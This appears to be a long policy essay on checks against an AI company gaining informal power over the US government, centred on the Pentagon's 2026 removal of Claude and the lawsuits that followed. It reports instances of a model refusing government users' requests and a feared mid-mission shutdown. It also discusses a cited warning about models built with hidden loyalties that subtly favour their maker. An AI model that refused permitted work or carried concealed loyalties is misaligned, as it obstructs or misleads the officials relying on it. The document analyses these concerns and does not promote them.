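Investigation is the fastest check lawmakers have. In early December, members of both parties angrily questioned Huang about claims that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. He said he had not known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues report that subpoenas for Nvidia's board look likely even before Democrats take over, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Huang's good relations with Trump did not spare him this scrutiny,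 which is some evidence that winning over the president is not enough.

Congressional subpoenas work better on companies than on the administration. A president can claim that his conversations with advisers are confidential, and the Justice Department, which he controls, decides whether to prosecute an official who defies Congress. A company can't make that claim, and its executives worry about its share price. If a company and the White House made a private arrangement, Congress would probably first learn about it from the company's records.

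The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. Roberts noted that it keeps this power even though the president is free to fire people. Democrats could demand that Trump fill the empty Democratic seats at the FTC before they approve anyone else. But he could respond by nominating no one, since the commission has been operating with only Republicans.

Congress also controls spending and can attach conditions to an agency's budget. Trump would have to sign the bill, but he needs spending bills to keep the government open, so Democrats would have something to bargain with.

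Reversing a presidential decision by statute is much harder. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Mesa's figures, Democrats would be 13 votes short in the Senate and about 35 short in the House. A company with the president on its side therefore needs only 34 senators, or 146 representatives, to protect what he has given it, far fewer than it would need to get a law of its own passed.

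Some Republicans might supply the missing votes on some subjects. After the administration permitted sales of advanced AI chips to China, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. The bill would require Congress to review export licences for such chips. A company seeking a licence would then have to satisfy legislators as well as the president, but Trump could veto this bill too.

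## Government dependence on a single AI supplier

A president's threats against a company are much weaker if the government cannot do without what the company sells. Amalgamated Copper could bring Montana to a halt in 1903 because the state depended on it. Federal agencies could come to depend on an AI company in a similar way without anyone planning it, through many small decisions that each save time or money.

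### How a supplier gains leverage

Dependence usually begins when an agency gives its staff a chatbot in a cheap trial. If they like it, engineers connect the model to the agency's records and adapt the agency's software to work with it, and security officials approve it for secret data. The agency can still switch suppliers, but it would have to repeat all this work.

An agency that depends on an AI supplier starts to lose its own skills. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, whose software the military uses to plan operations, said in an interview that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the software, so he has reason to exaggerate, but even a tenfold saving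 would soon leave the military with too few trained planners to go back to the old method.

As leaving gets more expensive, the supplier can ask for more. Suppose a model saves an agency $500 million a year, the best rival model would save it $450 million, and switching would cost $100 million once. Over five years, leaving would cost the agency:

5 × $50 million + $100 million = $350 million

The supplier could raise its price by up to the cost of switching before the agency would do better by leaving. If no other model could do the work, leaving would cost the agency the entire $2.5 billion it would otherwise save by using the model. The lack of a substitute therefore gives a supplier far more power than switching costs do.

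A supplier with this much leverage could ask for a policy instead of money, or refuse to allow a use it disliked. In 2022 Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. A refusal like that can decide a military operation, but this is much less power than setting a government's taxes or choosing its judges.

### Who supplies federal agencies

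Four companies have supplied most of the advanced models that federal agencies use. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported on the Pentagon's awards to them. The same companies also offered their models to the whole government for almost nothing:

| Company | Pentagon contract, 2025 | Government-wide offer, 2025 | Military use in autumn 2026 |
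| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | up to $200 million, June | $1 per agency for a year, August | Classified systems; GenAI.mil since August 2026 |
| Anthropic | up to $200 million, July | $1 per agency for a year, August | Excluded, apart from exemptions |
| Google | up to $200 million, July | $0.47 per agency, August | Classified systems; GenAI.mil since December 2025 |
| xAI | up to $200 million, July | $0.42 per agency for 18 months, September | Classified systems; GenAI.mil since August 2026 |

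These prices cannot cover the cost of running the models. The companies presumably hope that agencies will pay full price once their staff rely on the product. But several companies made such offers within weeks of each other, so agencies could try them all. That makes it harder for any one company to lock them in.

GenAI.mil is a Pentagon website that gives more than 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for unclassified work. Google was its only supplier for nearly nine months, until ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Meanwhile, Anthropic was the only supplier on the Pentagon's classified systems. So in early 2026 the military had several AI contracts but depended on one company on GenAI.mil and another on its classified systems.

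Companies that don't lead in AI models may be even harder to replace. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and targeting data and lets users choose among different companies' models. The military can now switch models fairly easily, but replacing Maven itself would be much harder. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, and the Army signed a separate agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. SpaceX has also become more important because it bought xAI in February 2026 and now supplies both rockets and a leading model.

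### SpaceX's threat in June 2025

The clearest American example of a supplier using the government's dependence against it came on 5 June 2025. Soon after Trump threatened his companies' contracts, Musk announced that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, the only American craft then carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to carry its astronauts, because Boeing's Starliner had come back without its crew the year before due to technical faults.

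Musk withdrew the threat within hours. The administration looked into cutting SpaceX's contracts, but officials found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel, The Wall Street Journal reported that July.

The government's dependence on SpaceX protected the company's contracts but did not help Musk stop Trump's budget bill. Carrying out the threat would have hurt SpaceX badly, because the government is one of its largest customers and might have taken control of the spacecraft. The episode suggests that a supplier can use such dependence to defend itself much more easily than to direct policy.

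### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model, Claude, is a better test of dependence on AI, because this time the government carried out its threat. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude the company's products from military systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), though a lower court had ruled against the government in a parallel case.

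The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei replied that the limits applied to broad areas of use, not to operational decisions. Any company may decline to sell something, and a customer with other suppliers loses little when one does. The Pentagon's complaint would be much stronger against a company with no competitors, because that company's contract terms would in effect become military policy.

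In March 2026 the Pentagon seemed close to depending on a single AI supplier. Anthropic's models were the only ones running on its classified systems, and troops were using Claude in the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

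The deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (Breaking Defense, 2026). Removing Claude was difficult partly because software companies buy from one another, so a customer may not know whose model an application uses. A contracts lawyer interviewed in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) doubted that contractors could be sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

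The Pentagon began testing replacements for Claude with 25 heavy users in early March, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September, and that all the work in Maven had moved months earlier. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 11 October Sankar said the military had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Civilian agencies found switching easier, and the State Department moved its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model within days.

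It is hard to tell what the military lost. Sankar said the change had no operational impact, and Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok faster. But Michael's department ordered the change, and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the ability to switch between models. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed features missing from the government's version, such as agents, so this is weak evidence that the replacement models are worse.

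The exemptions are better evidence of dependence than the missed deadlines. The March memo allowed them only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists". In June the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was reportedly still using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model (Breaking Defense, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026). The government could replace Claude for sorting intelligence reports, but apparently did not want to give up the best model for the NSA's work.

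Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, so it did not prevail over the government. The Pentagon did not get everything it wanted either, because OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms but quickly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Even a government with several suppliers can face the same objection from more than one of them.

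The replacement took about seven months, which is quick for a large government technology project but too slow for a crisis. It worked because competitors had models of similar quality ready. If Anthropic had been far ahead, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting the limits and fighting with much worse tools.

### What a far-ahead company could add

A company far ahead of its competitors could also make discoveries that the government needs and cannot make itself. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while their researchers were testing unreleased models. The companies told the government before the public and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the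 newer post-quantum standards.

Breaking codes is one of the NSA's main jobs, and it may employ more mathematicians than any other American organisation, but the companies had probably overtaken the government in this field. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, called the discovery new, although the NSA could have known about these weaknesses already and kept quiet.

Both companies cooperated and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, the NSA had called on 2 December for a faster move to new encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week and cybersecurity shares rose. Whoever controls the timing of such news can therefore move markets and help or embarrass an administration.

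Because two companies made the discovery, neither could have hidden it for long. A company with no close competitor could have decided alone whether to tell the government, how much to tell it, and when. Officials who wanted early warning of the next weakness would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company, and might treat it leniently without being threatened or even asked.

Any one secret of this kind loses its value fairly quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, and these weaknesses will matter much less to the government once it has done the same. A company would keep its leverage only if it continued to make important discoveries that nobody else could match.

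A dominant supplier could also influence the advice that officials get. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a developer could build hidden loyalties into a model. A model that helped draft regulations might then favour its maker in ways too small to notice. As with safety tests, comparing its drafts with those of other companies' models would help reveal the bias only if those models were nearly as good. There is no public evidence that any company has done this to the US government.

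### Could the government lose the ability to restrain AI?

Some researchers think governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could contribute, from untracked chips to dangerous models whose deletion nobody can verify. Two of them are society's growing dependence on AI, which makes restraint more disruptive, and the political influence of AI companies. Barnett argues that each makes the other worse, and considers the companies' influence reversible but society's dependence difficult to reverse.

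Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and he is describing possibilities rather than measuring them, but his distinction is still useful. Californians broke the Southern Pacific's political power and kept using its trains. Similarly, a country could depend on AI for almost everything and still replace one supplier with another, as the Pentagon did. General dependence on AI leads to rule by one company only if that company has no adequate competitor.

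Barnett cites *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which argues more broadly that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to the companies. This could happen even if the companies never made any demands. It remains a prediction, and AI companies currently pay only a small share of federal taxes.

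Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, co-authored with Horowitz, that the government is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

### What the government could do about it

Using several suppliers is the simplest protection, and it is now official policy. Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026 directing agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple companies. By then the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum is also meant to stop any company from disabling or changing, without approval, a model that the military relies on. Agencies must end agreements with companies that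 show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement expert at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that these rules will have little effect until officials write them into individual contracts. The main penalty is to end the contract, which would hurt the government more than the company if no other model were good enough, and better drafting cannot fix that weakness. Even now, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, questions how the country benefits from depriving itself of a leading company's talent and technology.

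Open-weight models give more lasting protection because the developer publishes the trained model itself. An agency can copy it to its own computers and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Open models are weaker, though, because the companies with the strongest models keep them closed. An open model would limit what a dominant company could charge for routine work, but it would not replace that company's model for tasks that only the strongest models can do.

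The government can also compel a supplier by law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders, though most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 before banning the company instead. The threat implied that Claude was indispensable, which was hard to reconcile with a ban that treated it as a danger.

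The act is best suited to products that a company already makes. The government could probably use it to get more access to an existing model, or to get access sooner. It is much less clear whether the government could use it to make a company retrain a model without its safeguards, and a company that objected would sue.

Nationalisation would go further, but the president cannot do it alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Nationalising an AI company worth $1 trillion would therefore cost about a seventh of annual federal spending.

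Taking temporary control of the company would be cheaper than buying it. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a law that Congress had passed the year before, paid the owners for their use, and gave them back in 1920. But a company that had won over the president would have little to fear from such a law, because the president would have to decide to use it.

If a president took over an AI company, officials could keep its existing models running, since the company could not easily move its American data centres out of reach. Improving the models would be much harder if the researchers resigned. Emergency powers would therefore work fairly well against a company that threatened to switch off its model, but much less well against one that stopped giving the government its best work.

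## Courts as a check

Federal judges can block a government decision that favours or punishes a company. But they cannot open a case themselves, so someone must be able and willing to sue.

### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a person or company needs standing. They must show that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury, or is about to, and that a court order would help. Disliking a policy is not enough, and in most cases neither is paying the taxes that fund it.

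A company often has standing to sue when the government favours a rival. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, arguing that Trump had interfered because he disliked Bezos. A judge halted the work in February 2020, and in July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract. It later divided the replacement among four companies. No judge decided whether Trump had interfered, but the lawsuit helped keep the Pentagon from relying on one cloud supplier. A dominant AI company might have no rival with the money and motive to sue, as Amazon had.

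It is harder to find anyone with standing when the company and the government agree. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia might have had a good case against giving the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China. But Nvidia agreed to pay, and nobody else has an obvious injury to sue over.

Courts are weakest when the government favours a company by doing nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a president told regulators to leave a dominant AI company alone, a judge probably could not order them to investigate it. This gap is serious because a captured agency can greatly help a company just by neglecting its job. State attorneys general and people harmed by the company could still sue it directly.

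### What judges can order

Judges have several kinds of order available:

- A preliminary injunction freezes a policy while the case continues. A judge can issue one within days or weeks.
- After a full hearing, a judge can set aside an agency's decision if it was unlawful or badly reasoned, or if officials skipped a required step.
- A judge can make a company pay people it has harmed. The government is immune from many claims of this kind.
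- A judge can fine or jail people who disobey, which is called holding them in contempt.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a federal judge generally may not issue an injunction protecting people who have not sued. Large groups can still sue together in a class action, but that takes more work at the start of a case, when speed matters most.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

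Anthropic's lawsuits over its 2026 blacklisting are the main test so far of how courts handle a fight between the government and an AI company. The two sides did not dispute most of the facts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A Pentagon spokesman denied wanting to use AI for either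 purpose, according to Fox News, so the argument was mostly about who should decide the limits on military use.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without its usage limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

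Hegseth then made formal designations, both dated 3 March, under two laws. Emil Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind them. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes for appeal. The 2018 law sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and gives a company 60 days to file (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

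| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Passed in 2010, for national security systems | Passed in 2018, for information technology across government |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, for the Pentagon |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |

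### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism.

Lin thought the government's own words decided the question. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and attacked its ideology, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage from a company they had just threatened to declare essential.

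The memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government stopped defending that claim in court after Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to cut all ties with the company.

Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk. Fortune reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

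The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a reasonable case for the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over its lawful uses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

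Two of the three appeals judges accepted an argument much like Thayer's. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority feared that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of a mission.

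They rejected the retaliation claim because they believed the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

Lin had looked at the same incidents and thought them minor. The refusals she examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in the overseas operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

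Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. She had already called the designation an overreach at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The definition covers anyone who might sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The dispute is over whether an openly stated limit can count as manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its answer when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

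Part of the conflict between the two courts comes from the wording of the laws, since "any person" covers far more suppliers than "an adversary". They also disagree outright about motive. Lin has the better evidence about why Trump and Hegseth went so far, because both men gave their reasons in public. The majority has a good point about the contract. The Pentagon wanted the same term from every AI supplier, and it would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had never spoken to a journalist. That justifies ending the contract, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Claude out of other companies' work for the Pentagon, which the 2018 law allows only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

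On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by early December.

### Deference on national security

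Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security because officials have secret information and military expertise that judges lack, and because voters can hold a president responsible if a war goes badly. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, during the war with Iran, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets its AI. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order. Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic, was also on that panel and did not dissent from leaving the ban in place for the time being.

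This deference could help a company seeking informal rule. A president who wanted to favour one AI company could have its main competitor declared a supply chain risk. On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, he would need little more than a contract dispute and a prediction about what might go wrong. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That slightly overstates the secretary's power, because the 2018 law still requires written findings and allows an appeal, but these safeguards give a rival little protection if the court rarely questions the findings.

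An article in Just Security proposes that judges defer to real expertise but check for pretext. They would ask whether the penalty goes further than the risk the law addresses, and whether the government's own records contradict its stated reason. The second question comes from a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The test seems sensible because a judge can check the government's records against its stated reason without military expertise.

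Congress could also settle the question. As of late July 2026, a version of the next annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company merely for declining contract terms.

### Protecting companies from the state

In the Anthropic case, judges had to decide whether to protect a company from the government, whereas checking informal rule would require them to protect the public from a company that the government was helping. A final victory for Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence that courts could restrain a dominant company that the president supported. It would still matter indirectly, because a president who can ruin any AI company that disobeys him can also eliminate the competitors of one that cooperates.

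The First Amendment protects companies that criticise the government, and Lin relied on it in Anthropic's favour, but it also makes corporate power harder to limit. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court used it to protect corporate spending on elections. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed briefs supporting the First Amendment claims in both cases.

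The two protections can be separated, as they were before 2010, when a company could criticise a president freely but could not spend its own money urging people to vote against him. Some campaigners want to amend the Constitution so that corporations have no constitutional rights. That would make it easier to limit a dominant AI company's political spending, but it would also remove the company's best defence against a president who wanted to use it. Montana's initiative avoids most of this problem because it applies only to election spending.

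### The tariff ruling

Courts can still stop a policy that a president cares about deeply. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs. Two of the three justices he had appointed joined the majority.

Most of the plaintiffs were small importers, including a toy company and a wine seller, and a nonprofit law firm represented some of them for free. They had standing because they had to pay the tariffs. The biggest AI companies, whose equipment Trump had largely exempted, did not lead the challenge.

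The ruling is strong evidence that the Supreme Court will sometimes rule against a president on a central policy, and that plaintiffs need not be rich to win. But the case took about ten months, during which the government collected well over $100 billion. Trump also announced a new worldwide tariff the same day, under a different law that allows such a tariff for 150 days unless Congress extends it.

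### Delay, settlement and cost

The delay in court hurt Anthropic's position at the Pentagon more than either final ruling did. Lin issued her first order 17 days after the company sued, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide its case. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models. If the full court rules for Anthropic, the company may compete for military contracts again, but no judge will order the Pentagon to switch back.

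Many disputes end before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI law while lawsuits against it were still pending. Legal rights are also a weak check on a president if most of the people who have them are afraid to use them. In 2025 Trump issued orders punishing several large law firms. Four firms sued and won in the trial courts, but nine others made deals with him, promising free legal work worth about $940 million in total.

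Anthropic had the resources to fight the Pentagon in court. It had excellent lawyers, and outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, while only one brief supported the Pentagon. A small software supplier in the same position would probably have accepted the contract.

Wealth helps a company just as much when it is the defendant. A company earning $33 billion a year could spend $50 million on a single case, or about 0.15% of its profit. Class actions partly offset this advantage, because lawyers will sue a rich company in return for a share of the winnings. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the case settled before trial, so no appeals court ruled on what AI companies may do with pirated books.

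A company can also try to limit who can sue it. In January 2024, a Tesla shareholder with nine shares persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel Musk's pay package, then worth about $56 billion. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, which in 2025 let companies set a minimum holding for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3% of its shares, worth tens of billions of dollars. Delaware's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025.

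### Obeying court orders

Judges depend on the executive branch to carry out their orders, even when those orders are against the executive itself. The marshals who enforce them work for the Justice Department, and a president can pardon an official whom a judge convicts of criminal contempt. The Washington Post found in July 2025 that the Trump administration faced accusations of defying or frustrating the courts in 57 of 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against it. Some of these accusations concerned slow or partial compliance. The administration has usually appealed rather than openly refused to obey, and it stopped collecting the emergency tariffs after it lost in court.

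Companies are easier for courts to control. A judge can fine a company more each day until it obeys a court order, and can have its American bank accounts seized. These penalties would work less well against a dominant AI company if the government needed its models so badly that officials did not want the order enforced.

### Choosing the judges

A company could also try to influence who becomes a judge. In most states, judges on the highest court face elections, which makes them easier targets than federal judges. While the coal company Massey Energy was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict, its chief executive spent $3 million helping Brent Benjamin win a seat on West Virginia's highest court. Benjamin then twice voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that he should have stepped aside.

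Heavy spending does not always win judicial elections. In 2025 Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race while Tesla was suing the state over its car dealership law. The candidate they supported lost by about ten points.

A company would need much longer to capture the federal judges. There are about 870 permanent judgeships, and recent presidents have filled around 235 of them in a four-year term, so even a company that chose every nominee would pick about 27% of the judges in one term. From January 2027, Trump will also need some Democratic votes in the Senate to confirm anyone.

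Judges also do not always vote with the party that appointed them. President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented in the Anthropic litigation, although the rulings look partisan at first because Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and Biden appointed Lin, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) noted. The Supreme Court is the more realistic target because it has only nine members, and one or two new justices can change the law for the whole country.

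## The press as a check

Judges and voters often rely on journalists to find out what a company or an official has done, since judges can act only when somebody brings them a case and voters can't punish what they don't know about. A company seeking informal rule would therefore have good reason to control the news, or at least to keep its own dealings out of it.

### What bribes cost in Peru

The best evidence that the press matters more than other checks comes from Peru in the 1990s. President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed people in every institution that might have restrained the government. He kept signed receipts and filmed many of the deals. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare what he paid between 1998 and 2000:

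| Who took the bribes | Usual payment per month | Total per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of Congress | $5,000–20,000 | less than $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges (a guess, because the records are incomplete) |
| Television channels | about $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three best-paid | more than $3 million |

Channel 2 agreed, for $500,000 a month, to let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and to broadcast nothing about election candidates without his written approval.

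McMillan and Zoido give two explanations for the difference in price. Montesinos needed only some of the politicians and judges. He bought 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress, and three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to win a vote, so he could turn down anyone who asked too much. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him. Through television, millions of people also learn the same thing at once. Most people will protest only if they expect others to join them, and for that they need to know that others have heard the news too.

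The prices are an imperfect measure of importance. Channel owners were much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that the difference in wealth explains the whole gap, because the channels were deep in debt, which probably made them cheaper to buy.

The way the government fell is better evidence. In September 2000 an opposition politician obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play it down. Channel N, the one channel he had not bribed, was a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, but it showed the tape over and over. The bigger channels then broadcast it too, and the government collapsed.

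Montesinos had powers that no company has. After Channel 2 broadcast investigations of the intelligence service in 1997, the government took away the citizenship of its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. A company could do this only with a government's help. But a company can legally pay news organisations, including by buying advertising, which Montesinos also used. He directed government advertising to friendly outlets, and the state became Peru's biggest advertiser.

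### Why many outlets are harder to silence

Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006) presents a mathematical model of the problem Montesinos faced. In the model, a government wants to hide a damaging story that every news outlet has. An outlet that publishes the story attracts readers and advertising, but shares them with any other outlet that publishes it.

Suppose the story is worth $10 million to an outlet that has it alone, and silence is worth $60 million to the government. If ten outlets all published, they would earn $1 million each, so $10 million in bribes might seem enough to stop them. But once nine have agreed to keep quiet, the tenth can earn the full $10 million by publishing. Every outlet is in this position, so the government has to pay each of them $10 million:

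10 × $10 million = $100 million

This is more than the outlets' silence is worth to the government, so it doesn't try to buy it. With five outlets, silence would cost $50 million, and the government would pay.

The price of silencing the press also falls if a favour costs the government less than it is worth to the owner. A president who approves a merger may give an owner something very valuable and lose little himself. If each favour worth $10 million to an owner cost him only $5 million, he could silence all ten outlets for $50 million. Besley and Prat therefore expect owners with other businesses to be easier to influence than owners who only publish news. Until 2003 the Italian carmaker Fiat controlled two of the country's three leading national newspapers, while its profits depended partly on government policy on car imports and roads.

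Besley and Prat's figures from 88 countries are consistent with the model. National leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the five biggest newspaper companies had more than three-quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude. Causation may also run the other way, with long-serving leaders helping friends to buy up the newspapers.

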